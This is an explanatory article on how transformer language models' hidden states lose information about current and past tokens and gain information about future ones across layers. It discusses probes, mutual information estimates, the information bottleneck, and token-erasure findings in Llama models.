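# How transformer layers lose past tokens and come to predict future ones

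## What a hidden state is and what is measured in it

A language model computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is. It handles text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and it writes by repeatedly picking a token and appending it to the text. Most large language models are decoder-only transformers, in which information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. Each token has its own vector of numbers, called the hidden state, which a stack of layers rewrites step by step. At the bottom of the stack, the vector encodes the token the model has just read, and at the top, the model uses the vector to predict the next token. Researchers disagree about where in the stack the vector shifts from encoding the current token to predicting the next one, how abruptly this happens, and whether the current token is then gone from the vector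 or just hard to find.

### One token on its way up

A token's position is its place in the text. If each word in "She poured the tea into a cup" is one token, "tea" is at position 4. For the hidden state at that position, "tea" is the current token, "the" is the previous token, "into" is the next token, and "a" and "cup" are later tokens. Below, h(t, ℓ) is the hidden state at position t after layer ℓ.

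The process starts with a table lookup. The embedding matrix has one row of numbers for each entry in the vocabulary, and the row for "tea" becomes h(4, 0). Every "tea" in every text starts from the same row. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (Monea, Godey and colleagues, 2026) describes an architecture in which the row does not contain the token's position. Position enters only later, inside attention.

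Each layer then does two things. The first is attention, the only operation that carries information from one position to another. An attention layer consists of several heads that run in parallel. A head multiplies the hidden state at position 4 by a learned matrix to get a query, and multiplies the hidden states at positions 1 to 4 by two other matrices to get a key and a value for each. It cannot use positions 5 and up. The better a key matches the query (by a scaled dot product), the more weight its position gets. The weights sum to 1, and the head outputs the weighted sum of the values, multiplied by one more matrix. Several words could easily follow "tea", such as "party", "bag" and "and", but a head that puts weight on "poured" can raise the probability of "into". *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes heads in small one-layer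 models in the same way, as attending from the present token to an earlier one and adjusting the probabilities of the next token.

While it generates text, a model stores the keys and values of every position in a key-value cache so that it does not have to recompute them for each new token. Later positions can access position 4 only through this cache. When the model has reached "a", and "cup" and "glass" are both candidates for the next token, the information that the drink was tea comes ultimately from the keys and values cached for position 4.

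The second operation, the feed-forward layer, works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

Neither operation replaces the hidden state. Each adds its output to it:

a(t, ℓ) = h(t, ℓ−1) + attention output

h(t, ℓ) = a(t, ℓ) + feed-forward output

Elhage and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream. The hidden state h(t, ℓ) is the embedding at position t plus everything that layers 1 to ℓ have added there. The stream is the only channel between components, which *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a formal proposition. Any information about the text that the upper layers use must therefore be in the hidden states below them.

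Elhage and colleagues point out that information in the stream persists until some layer deletes it, which a layer can do by adding the negative of what an earlier layer wrote. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, state that the additive form ensures that information is preserved, but this holds only as long as no layer cancels it. If the input token fades, the architecture alone does not explain it, so some learned computation must contribute.

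Before each attention and feed-forward operation, the network normalises a copy of the hidden state. The common variant, RMSNorm, divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and multiplies each entry by a learned weight. As the hidden state grows, a fixed component such as the original embedding therefore contributes less to the normalised copy. After the last layer, the network normalises once more and applies the unembedding, a matrix that turns the vector into one score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

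### The claim, and why it is plausible

What the hidden state holds at the first and last layers is not in dispute. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes it much as above, with little more than the identity of the current token at the first layer and a vector that the unembedding turns into the prediction at the last. The claim about the layers in between goes back to *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, in which Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) wrote that from the bottom to the top of a left-to-right language model, "information about the past gets lost and predictions about the future get formed". If so, the current and previous tokens should become harder to read from the hidden state with depth, and the next and later tokens should become easier.

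The training target makes this plausible. The input at position t is token t, but the loss there is −log p(token t+1 | tokens 1 to t). This loss doesn't reward the model for being able to repeat "tea" at position 4, and whether the drink was tea or coffee hardly matters for predicting "into". Voita and colleagues use the information bottleneck principle. Under this principle, a network trained to predict an output Y from an input X tends to keep the information in X that is relevant to Y and drop the rest.

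But the same hidden state also supplies the keys and values that later positions read, so training also favors keeping information those positions can use. This doesn't apply to the output of the last layer. The keys and values of layer ℓ come from the hidden states after layer ℓ−1, so in a standard transformer only the unembedding reads the last layer's output.

Unlike the current token, the previous token, "the", should become easier to read from the hidden state at first and harder later. At the bottom, h(4, 0) contains no information about "the" except what "tea" suggests about the word before it, so attention has to bring in the rest. The hidden state at a single position can gain information about the input in higher layers by drawing on other positions, but all the hidden states of a layer taken together cannot, because each layer computes them only from the layer below.

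### Entropy and mutual information

"Harder to read" needs a number. Information theory starts from the uncertainty about a variable X, here the identity of a token, and measures it by the entropy

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log p(x),

where the sum runs over all values that X can take. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, and with natural logarithms it is the nat, about 1.44 bits. If Z is a second variable, such as a hidden state, then the conditional entropy H(X|Z) is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, for someone who knows Z. The mutual information is the difference:

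I(X;Z) = H(X) − H(X|Z).

Suppose the word X after "She poured the" is "tea", "coffee", "milk" or "juice", each with probability 1/4. Then H(X) = log₂ 4 = 2 bits. A hidden state Z that has a different vector for each word leaves no uncertainty, so it carries all 2 bits. Now suppose a layer merges the words into two pairs, giving "tea" and "coffee" one vector and "milk" and "juice" another. Each vector leaves two equally likely words, so H(X|Z) = 1 bit and I(X;Z) = 2 − 1 = 1 bit. The layer has kept whether the drink is hot, which helps predict "cup" later, but lost which of the two drinks in the pair it was.

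The probabilities are known in this toy case, but in a real model Z is a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers that almost never repeats exactly, and nobody can write down p(x|z). Voita and colleagues therefore grouped hidden states into clusters and used the cluster's label in place of the vector, while most later work trains a probe.

### What a probe's loss can tell

A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a hidden state h and returns a probability for each possible value of X. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) gives the usual form, softmax(Wh + b), where training adjusts the matrix W and the vector b while the language model stays frozen. The researcher chooses what X is. If X is the previous token, the probe measures how well a linear rule can recover "the" from the hidden state over "tea", and if X is the next token, it measures how well such a rule can predict "into" from that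 same state.

The probe's score is its held-out loss, which is the average of −ln q(x|h), in nats, over examples it did not see in training. Here q(x|h) is the probability the probe gave to the right token. A loss of 0 means that this probability was 1 every time, and a loss of 2.3 nats means that its geometric mean was about 0.1.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, showed how this loss relates to mutual information. Write p(x|z) for the true probabilities and q(x|z) for the probe's. The expected loss then splits into two parts:

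expected loss = H(X|Z) + D,

where D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between p and q, a measure of how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. D is never negative. Subtracting both sides from H(X) gives

H(X) − expected loss = I(X;Z) − D ≤ I(X;Z).

So the entropy of the token minus the probe's loss is a lower bound on the hidden state's information about the token, and a better probe gives a tighter bound. In practice, we can only estimate this bound, because H(X) and the loss both come from a finite sample. The examples must be held out because a probe can memorise its training set, and its loss on that set may fall below H(X|Z).

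In the merged drinks example, H(X) = ln 4 = 1.386 nats. A perfect probe gives each word of the right pair a probability of 0.5, so its loss is 0.693 and the bound is 1.386 − 0.693 = 0.693 nats, which equals the 1 bit of information in the hidden state. For the same hidden state, a mediocre probe that gives 0.4 to each word of the right pair and 0.1 to each of the others has a loss of 0.916, and the bound drops to 0.470 nats.

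A loss that rises from one layer to the next therefore has two possible causes. H(X|Z) may have grown, which means information is gone, or D may have grown because the layer has moved the information into a code that the probe cannot read. For an extreme example of the second case, let the hidden state be a single number that is −3 for "tea", 3 for "coffee", −1 for "milk" and 1 for "juice". The hot drinks are exactly those more than 2 away from zero. But a linear probe's score changes at a constant rate along the number line, so the probe can do no better than assign hot and cold equal probability every time. Its loss is ln 2 and its bound is zero, even though the hidden state still contains the whole bit.

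Researchers disagree about which probe to use. Many prefer simple ones because a powerful probe might learn the task by itself. Pimentel and colleagues argue instead that anyone estimating mutual information should use the best-performing probe available, however complex. Their argument is sound for that aim, but a linear probe is useful for another. Every attention head and feed-forward layer begins with a linear map of the (normalised) hidden state, so a linear probe shows roughly how much information the next component could pick up directly. Information that a given kind of decoder can extract is called "usable information".

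Kim (2026) reports in *Which State Should Prediction Read?* that a linear probe for the previous token in a 12-layer transformer had a held-out loss of 2.16 nats after layer 10 and 3.98 nats after layer 12. The geometric mean of the probability the probe gave the correct token fell from about one in nine to about one in 54. H(X) is the same at both layers and cancels out, so the lower bound fell by 1.82 nats, or 2.6 bits. We can't tell from these figures how much of that drop is lost information and how much is recoding.

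The fading also doesn't always go steadily in one direction. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, probed Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 models for the current token. The loss was low in the earliest layers, peaked around the middle, fell partway and rose again near the top. Unlike the usual probe, theirs maps the hidden state back towards the model's own input embeddings and scores each token by similarity.

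The same ambiguity affects attempts to read a model's future output from a hidden state. A logit lens applies the model's own unembedding to an intermediate hidden state. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) note in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* that the unembedding can be regarded as the weights of a probe with one class per token. In two models with 32 billion parameters, Lombardo and colleagues found that the logit lens detected almost nothing of the model's eventual output until the last phase of the stack. A lens with a learned correction for each layer ranked that output first at about 20% of positions from layer 1 on. Much of the information that seemed absent from earlier layers was therefore present, but encoded in a form that did not match the unembedding.

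### Reading and intervening

Probes and lenses read a hidden state without changing it, so they can show that it correlates with a token but not that the model uses the correlation. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) gives an example with a probe for true and false statements. The internal features closest to the probe's direction were often not the ones that drove the model's behaviour. Features chosen for both their closeness to that direction and how active they were changed the behaviour nearly three times as often.

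Finding out what a model uses requires changing something inside it and measuring the effect on the output. Ablation removes a component's contribution, for instance by setting it to zero. Activation patching runs the model on two inputs, copies a hidden state or a head's output from one run into the other, and records how the prediction changes. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) applies both patching and probes to a 12-layer vision transformer that counts objects in an image. In the middle layers, probes recovered the count only poorly from the image patches that contained objects, yet replacing the hidden state of one such patch with one from another image could change the answer. In the final layers, probes read the count from these patches with over 90% accuracy, but replacing their hidden states had no effect. Although the study covers an image model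 and a narrow task, the same caution applies to language models. A probe can recover a token from a hidden state that no longer affects the output, and a hidden state that probes read poorly may still affect it.

Kim ablated attention heads in the same 12-layer language model used in the probing experiments. Ablating the three heads that attend most strongly to the previous token raised the loss by 0.300 nats on tokens that the model could have copied from earlier in the text. Ablating control heads, which attend little to the previous token, raised it by 0.018 nats. The model therefore depends on a record of previous tokens, even though probes recover that record poorly from its top hidden state.

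Interventions also have weaknesses. Ferrando and colleagues warn that zeroed or noisy activations can push a network into states that never occur in normal use, and that later components sometimes compensate for the damage, which makes the altered part look less important than it is.

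## Mutual information with input and output tokens at each layer

Voita and colleagues published the first direct measurement of this change in 2019. For each layer, they estimated how much information the hidden state at one position carries about the current token and about the token the model must predict there. They compared three training objectives because they suspected the objective determines which information fades.

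### One architecture, three objectives

The models are small by current standards, with six layers, hidden states of 512 numbers, eight attention heads per layer and a vocabulary of about 32,000 subwords. All three started from the same initial parameters and trained on the same text, which in the main experiments came from 5.8 million English–German sentence pairs. The findings also held for English–French data, for training sets of 2.5 to 38 million pairs, and for other random initialisations.

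One model was a left-to-right language model trained only on the English side. Another was a masked language model like BERT, with attention running in both directions. During training, 15% of the tokens are picked at random. Most of these are replaced with a mask symbol, some are replaced with a random token, and the rest are left unchanged. The model must then predict the original token at each picked position. The last was a translation model, with an encoder that reads the English sentence and a decoder that writes the German one. Voita and colleagues analysed only the encoder.

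The top layers of these models therefore serve different purposes at the position of "tea" in "She poured the tea into a cup". The language model has to produce a vector that predicts "into", while the masked model has to produce one that predicts "tea" itself, whether or not "tea" was visible. The translation encoder doesn't have to predict any word from that position, but its decoder will need the information that the drink was tea.

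### The information bottleneck

The reason to expect compression goes back to Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*. They asked for the shortest code X̃ of a signal X that still preserves information about a second variable Y. In speech, for example, X may be the sound and Y the words. A transcript has far lower entropy than the recording, yet it keeps everything about the words. The best code minimises

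L = I(X̃;X) − β I(X̃;Y),

where β sets how much a bit about Y is worth compared with the cost of storing a bit about X.

In the earlier example of four equally likely drinks, Y can be the vessel, which is a cup for tea and coffee and a glass for milk and juice. A code that keeps all four drinks apart stores 2 bits about X and 1 bit about Y, so L = 2 − β. A code that only separates hot from cold drops the bit about X that doesn't help predict the vessel, so L = 1 − β, which is lower for every β. A code that lumps all four together has L = 0, so the hot–cold code is the best of the three when β exceeds 1.

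In *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015) applied the information bottleneck to neural networks by treating each layer as a code of the input. They argued that a network has to compress its input to generalise from a finite sample. Voita and colleagues predicted from this that models with different objectives should lose different information from layer to layer, because Y determines which information is relevant.

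However, the principle describes an ideal that the usual next-token loss doesn't enforce, since the loss rewards information about Y without penalizing information about X. Tishby and Zaslavsky saw no reason to believe that existing training algorithms would reach the optimum, and researchers still dispute whether deterministic networks compress their input in this sense. The principle makes it plausible that information about X fades across layers, but only measurement can establish that it does.

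### From vectors to counts

Voita and colleagues estimated mutual information by clustering whole hidden-state vectors. Earlier work on small networks had cut each neuron's range into bins and counted, but that doesn't work with 512 neurons because almost every hidden state would land in its own bin. At each layer of each model, they collected the hidden states of 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent subwords. They then sorted these vectors into 10,000 clusters using k-means, an algorithm that groups nearby vectors. Counts of how often each subword falls into each cluster give I(X;C), the mutual information between the token X and the cluster label C.

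If each cluster contains only one subword, the label identifies the token, so I(X;C) equals H(X), which is at most log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. If every cluster contains the subwords in the same proportions as the whole sample, I(X;C) is zero.

A cluster label cannot contain more information than the vector it came from, so the mutual information computed from the labels is, apart from sampling error, a lower bound on I(X;Z). The bound can be loose. Suppose one coordinate of the hidden state is 0 or 10 depending on the next token, and another is 0 or 0.1 depending on the current token. With two clusters, k-means will split the states by the large coordinate. If the two tokens are independent, the label then contains no information about the current token, although a linear probe could recover that token perfectly from the small coordinate.

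The number of clusters also limits how much information the measurement can capture. A label with 10,000 values holds at most 13.3 bits, while 1,000 current and 1,000 next tokens make a million possible pairs, which could require up to 19.9 bits. Real text uses far fewer pairs, and very unevenly, but the same labels still have to encode information about both tokens. As hidden states start to group by next token, the clusters may stop separating current tokens even if the vectors still do. Some of the measured loss of information about the input token could therefore be a side effect of the measured gain in information about the output token.

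The restriction to frequent subwords may also exaggerate the loss. In a separate analysis, Voita and colleagues compared adjacent layers using a correlation measure that ignores linear transformations. In the language model and the translation encoder, the hidden states of frequent tokens changed more from layer to layer than those of rare ones, although in the language model this difference shrank towards the top. A curve for rare tokens might well fall more slowly.

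Voita and colleagues acknowledged that mutual information is hard to estimate in high-dimensional spaces, and used other methods to check their results. Later researchers have kept the idea but changed the clustering. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) uses a small neural network to learn a codebook for blocks of hidden states, then measures the mutual information between the resulting codes. The codes deliberately leave out small variations as irrelevant to planning, so this method could also miss a faint trace of the current token.

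### What the estimates showed

In the language model, information about the current token fell with each layer from bottom to top. It also fell in the translation encoder, but much less, which fits the decoder's reliance on information about the exact word. In the masked model, it fell and then recovered in the top two layers. Voita and colleagues called these two phases "context encoding" and "token reconstruction".

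The masked model recovers information about the current token because its top layers build a prediction, and on unaltered text the token to predict is the current token. This experiment used unaltered text, so a rise in information about one was also a rise in information about the other. A second measurement separated the two by using only positions where the training procedure had replaced the original token with a random one. At those positions, information about the token in the input fell, while information about the original token rose.

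Measuring input and output together showed the same pattern in the language model. Information about the current token decreased with depth while information about the next token increased. These changes overlapped, whereas the two stages in the masked model were easier to tell apart.

These curves support the claim that the objective shapes what information fades across layers, since the three models had the same architecture, data and starting point. The comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of the prediction target, because the language model sees only earlier tokens while the other two see the whole sentence. The masked model also trained for a fixed million steps, while the others trained until they converged.

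### The data processing inequality

The masked model's recovery happens at single positions. A whole layer can't gain information about the text, and the reason is the data processing inequality. If W is computed from Z alone, without any other access to X, then

I(X;W) ≤ I(X;Z).

The proof takes two lines. The information that Z and W together carry about X can be split in two ways:

I(X;Z,W) = I(X;Z) + I(X;W|Z) = I(X;W) + I(X;Z|W).

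Once Z is known, W adds no information about X, so I(X;W|Z) = 0. The chain rule then gives I(X;Z) = I(X;W) + I(X;Z|W). The last term cannot be negative, so I(X;W) is at most I(X;Z).

Z stands for all the hidden states of layer ℓ−1 and W for all those of layer ℓ. As Tishby and Zaslavsky point out, the inequality also holds for the output Y, so the hidden states of a higher layer, taken together, never contain more information about the next token than those of a lower layer. The increase that Voita and colleagues report is in the share of this information available at one position.

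A single position escapes the inequality because h(t, ℓ) depends on other positions too. In the masked model and the translation encoder, attention runs in both directions, so "into" and "cup" can pick up the identity of "tea" in a low layer and pass it back higher up. A left-to-right model has no such route, because no earlier position has ever had access to token t. This limits what it can recover. Let C be the tokens before position t. Once C is fixed, the hidden states at all earlier positions are fixed as well, and h(t, ℓ) depends only on h(t, ℓ−1). The inequality then applies after all, in a conditional form:

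I(token t; h(t, ℓ) | C) ≤ I(token t; h(t, ℓ−1) | C).

Suppose a layer of a language model gives "tea" and "coffee" the same vector after a given opening. The higher layers at that position then contain no trace of which of the two words was there. If the text mentioned a teapot earlier, attention can still make "tea" the better guess, and in that sense the information about the current token may rise. The steady fall that Voita and colleagues found in their language model was therefore not mathematically necessary, though a full recovery like the masked model's would have been surprising. The partial recovery that Rizwan and colleagues found with their probe in newer decoder-only models must come from the context, or from an encoding that is easier for the probe to decode.

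A deeper hidden state can contain less information about the current token but more about the text as a whole. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) reports the entropy of hidden states in Llama 3.2-1B, estimated over 262,144 text samples at positions from 1 to 1,024. At a given position, deeper layers had higher entropy, and their entropy kept growing over longer stretches of preceding text before levelling off. Because the text fully determines the hidden state, the entropy of a discretised hidden state equals its mutual information with the text.

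### Tests with nearest neighbours

To check the estimates without clustering, Voita and colleagues looked at which hidden states lie close together. If the nearest neighbours of a hidden state for "is" mostly come from other occurrences of "is", token identity still mainly determines which states are close. If they come from a mixture of "is", "are" and "was", something else has become more important.

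Voita and colleagues drew 100 words at random from the 5,000 most frequent and collected 1,000 occurrences of each. To make the identity test harder, they added 9,000 occurrences of words with similar embeddings, so a random neighbour would match only 10% of the time. The share of matching neighbours followed nearly the same curves as the mutual information: a steady decline for the language model, a milder one for translation, and a dip and recovery for the masked model. They relate this to an earlier result by Zhang and Bowman, who found that untrained recurrent networks, which have not learned to discard anything, identified their input words better than trained ones.

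Information about a word's position in the sentence faded in a similar way. These models add a position vector to each embedding before the first layer. The test compared the position of each occurrence of a word with the positions of its five nearest neighbours. The translation encoder preserved position better than the other two models, and its top layer still arranged occurrences of "it" roughly by their position in the sentence.

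The tests on context come closest to testing the claim about past and future tokens. In the language model, neighbouring hidden states shared the previous token less often and the next token more often as depth increased. In the masked model, the tokens on both sides became more important up to the second layer and less important after that.

For syntax, Voita and colleagues used tags from combinatory categorial grammar, which state what a word combines with on each side. The tag of "poured" is (S\NP)/NP: the verb takes a noun phrase on its right, here "the tea", and another on its left, "She", and together they form a sentence. The left part of such a tag concerns past tokens and the right part future ones. The language model first gained information about the left part, then lost it while information about the right part was forming. So its hidden states gather some information about the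 past, presumably to make the prediction, before losing it, rather than only losing information from the first layer on.

These tests remove the limit of 10,000 labels and agree with the first curves, so the limit is unlikely to have caused the pattern. But they still rely on distance, so they miss any difference too small to change which hidden states are neighbours, even if a linear probe or an attention head could detect it. Voita and colleagues established that the current token stops dominating the arrangement of hidden states in the upper layers, but their methods can't show that information about the token is lost.

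### Do language models make weaker general representations?

In 2019, masked models were beating left-to-right models as a starting point for other language tasks, and the curves seemed to Voita and colleagues to explain why. They reasoned that a left-to-right model discards the current token and its past and has no access to the future, so it represents none of them well. Later work treats these two explanations, discarding and one-sided attention, differently.

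The discarding explanation applies mainly to the top layers, so if it is right, a lower layer of the same model should give a better general representation of the text. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Layer by Layer* on 32 tasks from a standard benchmark for text embeddings (vectors that represent a whole text), including classification, clustering and judging how similar two sentences are. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last one, by 2% to 16% on average, and the best layer was often near the middle. This held for decoder-only transformers, BERT and Mamba, a language model without attention.

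This fits Voita and colleagues' curves well for the language models, and it fits for BERT too, since BERT's top layers would be reconstructing tokens. But it weakens their conclusion, because a left-to-right model can contain a good general representation that a user who reads only the last layer will miss.

Skean and colleagues went further and traced the effect to autoregressive training, that is, training to predict the next element of a sequence. They measured how widely the hidden states of one text spread out. Given N hidden states as the rows of a matrix Z, let λᵢ be the eigenvalues of ZZᵀ divided by their sum. Their "prompt entropy" is, in the version they mostly use,

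S = −Σ λᵢ log λᵢ.

This measure is low when a few directions account for most of the variation. In Pythia, a family of decoder-only models, it dropped sharply in the middle layers, and the drop deepened during training. In BERT, it stayed high throughout. Among five image models, only the one trained to predict the next patch showed the same dip and performed best at an intermediate layer.

However, this entropy is not mutual information with a token, and it can dip without any information being lost. With four equal eigenvalues, S = ln 4 = 1.39 nats. Stretching one direction tenfold multiplies its eigenvalue by a hundred and lowers S to 0.16 nats, but reversing the stretch recovers every vector exactly. The layers where entropy dips also do best on the tasks, which would be odd if they had lost useful information. Skean and colleagues interpret the dip as the removal of noise, but their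 measure doesn't rule out a change in scale.

More recent results make the advantage of middle layers look smaller and less regular. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) trained linear classifiers on hidden states averaged over all positions of a text. They used 24 multilingual classification tasks and nine Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. Moving from the last layer to one at 60% of the depth changed accuracy by between −1.1 and +1.3 percentage points, and raised it by about half a point on average.

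The gain was larger, 2.4 points on average, when they used the normalised copy of the hidden state that enters the feed-forward operation at the same depth. Normalisation can hardly add information about the text, but it stops positions with very long vectors from dominating the average, which may be why it helps. Layers therefore seem to do better in such comparisons in good part because a simple classifier can use them more easily. That might also explain why Skean and colleagues found larger differences. Many of their tasks, such as clustering, compare embeddings directly by distance, without a trained classifier that could reweight the directions.

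Odonnat and colleagues also cast doubt on whether autoregressive training is the only cause. In image models trained with other objectives, intermediate layers often gave higher accuracy than the last layer when the test images differed strongly from the training images. After such a model was fine-tuned on the new images, accuracy rose steadily from layer to layer, up to the last. The last layers seem to specialise in whatever task the model was trained for, such as predicting the next token.

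The best layer for embeddings can also be near the top. Rizwan and colleagues found that scores on most types of embedding task rose from the early to the middle layers, fell, and recovered near the top. The peak was usually in the last few layers, though not always in the very last. *ReverseEOL* (2026) describes a method that prompts a model to sum up a sentence in one word and uses the hidden state at the end of the prompt as the embedding. On sentence similarity, the second-to-last layer was the best or close to it across several 7-billion-parameter models. This makes sense if the prompt makes the predicted token a summary of the sentence, because information about the next token is then also information about the sentence.

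Comparing training objectives requires models that differ in little else. In *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025) trained 38 models of 210 million to 1 billion parameters on the same data, then fine-tuned them with attention in both directions. Masked training generally gave better results, most clearly on question answering and on classifying whole sentences. Left-to-right training did as well or better on tasks that label individual tokens, such as finding names. If the main weakness of left-to-right models were that they discard the current token, they should do worst on these tasks. However, fine-tuning changes the weights, so it may restore information that the original top layer had lost.

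In *Seq vs Seq*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) found a clearer advantage for masked models trained on up to 2 trillion tokens of text. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, a masked model with 150 million parameters scored 89.2, while a left-to-right model with 400 million scored 88.2. The left-to-right models were better at generating text. Each study compares masked models that use two-way attention with next-token models that use one-way attention. Because the training objective and the attention pattern change together, neither study separates the effects of the two.

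Kowsher, Prottasha and colleagues (2025) emphasize the role of attention in *How Bidirectionality Helps Language Models Learn Better via Dynamic Bottleneck Estimation*. They prove that forward and backward representations together carry at least as much information about the input and output as the forward one alone. This is true but reveals little about actual models, because adding a second vector can never reduce information, and BERT doesn't store separate forward and backward vectors. They also estimated higher mutual information in two-way models than in one-way models. However, the models came from different developers and had different training data, and the estimation method itself trains towards higher mutual information, so these estimates are poor evidence about what ordinary training preserves.

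The two studies with matched models disagree about whether starting with next-token prediction and then switching to masked training works better than masked training throughout. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues got their best results by switching. Weller and colleagues gave models already trained on next-token prediction another 50 billion tokens of masked training, but these still could not match models trained with masking from the start. On a retrieval test at 400 million parameters, the switched model scored 41.4 and the model trained only with masking scored 42.2. Weller and colleagues suspect that switching did better in the other study because its training set was smaller, at 100 billion tokens, and next-token prediction learns from every token while masked training learns only from the tokens it hides.

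## Reading nearby tokens from Llama models with linear probes

A linear probe can pick out traces of a token that clustering and nearest-neighbour tests miss. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained probes on every layer of two decoder-only models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b. On ordinary text, they found the gradual change that Voita and colleagues had reported for a much smaller model. But at the last token of a name or multi-token word, the current and preceding tokens became much harder to read within about the first third of the layers.

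### A probe for each layer and offset

Each probe predicts the token at a fixed distance, or offset, from the position it reads. The offsets run from −3 to +1, so probes reading at "tea" in "She poured the tea into a cup" predict the tokens from "She" to "into". Feucht and colleagues trained one probe per offset at the embedding, at each of the 32 layers and at the final output, for a total of 170 probes per model. Training each probe took six to eight hours on one graphics card.

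*Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* trained its probes on only 428,000 tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text. In the released code, a probe for Llama-2-7b is a matrix that turns the 4,096 numbers of a hidden state into 32,000 scores, one for each vocabulary entry. It has 131 million weights and an average of 13 training examples per entry. Llama-3-8b has 128,256 entries, which gives about three examples for each. Many rare tokens can't have occurred at all, so the probes couldn't learn them. Their accuracy therefore understates what a linear decoder could read, probably more so for Llama-3-8b. Comparisons between layers of the same model are less affected.

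On 273,000 other tokens from the Pile, the probes for Llama-2-7b became less accurate at identifying the current and previous tokens as depth increased, and more accurate at predicting the next one. The decline was gradual and continued through all the layers. In Kim's 12-layer model, by contrast, the previous-token loss rose abruptly in the last two layers. In models with a separate stream for prediction, that loss stayed low through the last layer of the context-storing stream.

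These results don't necessarily conflict. Feucht and colleagues measured accuracy, the share of positions where the probe's top choice is right, while Kim measured loss. If the probability of the right token drops from 0.9 to 0.6, the loss rises by 0.41 nats, but the accuracy stays the same because the token still ranks first. The models also differ in size and training.

### Erasure at the end of a name

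To test the probes on names, Feucht and colleagues used CounterFact, a set of prompts about facts, such as "Mount Passel is in Antarctica". For each model, they kept only the prompts it completed correctly, which left 5,063 for Llama-2-7b and 5,495 for Llama-3-8b.

At the last token of the subject, such as "Wars" in "Star Wars", the probes' accuracy in predicting the current and previous tokens dropped steeply in the early layers. Other tokens in the same prompts showed no such drop. Feucht and colleagues call this effect "erasure" and, on their project page, place the drop around layer 10.

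Erasure depends on the name having several tokens. When the subject was a single token, the probes recovered the previous token nearly 100% of the time, more often than at tokens outside the subject. In longer names, accuracy also fell at the first and middle tokens, but less than at the last. The token just before a name stayed readable from the name's first token, or even became easier to read. So erasure mainly affects tokens within the same unit, and it is strongest at the unit's last token.

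CounterFact prompts are short and follow a few templates, so Feucht and colleagues repeated the test on 500 Wikipedia articles. The same drop appeared in Llama-2-7b at the last tokens of 36,723 names and 80,606 multi-token words. They identified the names with a standard text-analysis tool and the words by splitting the text at white space. Splitting this way leaves punctuation attached, so a short word followed by a comma probably counted as a multi-token word too.

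Feucht and colleagues give two reasons to doubt the simpler explanation that the probes' training text contained too few names. First, a shortage of names should have caused an equally sharp drop at their first and middle tokens. Second, the exact token sequences in the test were about equally rare in the training text whether or not they came from names, and the median sequence of either kind never occurred there. The effect remained after they removed the few common sequences.

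These checks make a shortage of examples an unlikely cause. Hidden states at the end of a name could still encode the same tokens differently, and a probe fitted mostly to other positions would misread them.

### The erasure score

Feucht and colleagues then used erasure to find out which token sequences a model treats as units. Their score compares the probes at layers 1 and 9, which are the second and tenth layers because they number layers from 0. Let δ(t, i) be the probability that the layer-1 probe gives to the true token at position t+i, minus the probability that the layer-9 probe gives it. Both probes read the hidden state at position t, so a positive δ means that the token has become harder to read. For a sequence of n tokens from position p to position q, the score is

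ψ = [δ(q, 0) + Σ s(t, i) δ(t, i)] / (1 + 2n).

The sum runs over every position t from p to q and over the offsets i = −1 and i = −2. The sign s(t, i) is +1 if position t+i lies inside the sequence and −1 if it lies before the start of the sequence.

Take "Cal|g|ary" in "the city of Calgary", where the bars mark the boundaries between tokens. A sequence of three tokens gives seven terms. The probabilities here are invented for illustration:

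| Hidden state over | Token to name | Layer 1 | Layer 9 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ary | ary | 0.9 | 0.2 | +0.7 |
| ary | g | 0.8 | 0.1 | +0.7 |
| ary | Cal | 0.5 | 0.1 | +0.4 |
| g | Cal | 0.8 | 0.5 | +0.3 |
| g | of | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| Cal | of | 0.8 | 0.9 | +0.1 |
| Cal | city | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

The contributions add up to 2.1, so the score is 2.1/7 = 0.30. The score rises when pieces of the word fade and falls when tokens from before the word fade, so it can be used to find word boundaries. In this example, the complete word scores highest. "g|ary" alone scores only 0.6/5 = 0.12, because the loss of "Cal" counts against it. If nothing changes at "of", the sum for "of Cal|g|ary" is still 2.1, but it has nine terms, so the score is 2.1/9 = 0.23.

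To segment a document, the algorithm scores every run of adjacent tokens, from single tokens to the whole text. It then accepts runs in descending order of score, skipping any that overlap one it has already accepted, until the segments cover the text. In a paragraph about the pianist Thelonious Monk, the top segments were "dramatic" (0.58) and "twists" (0.56).

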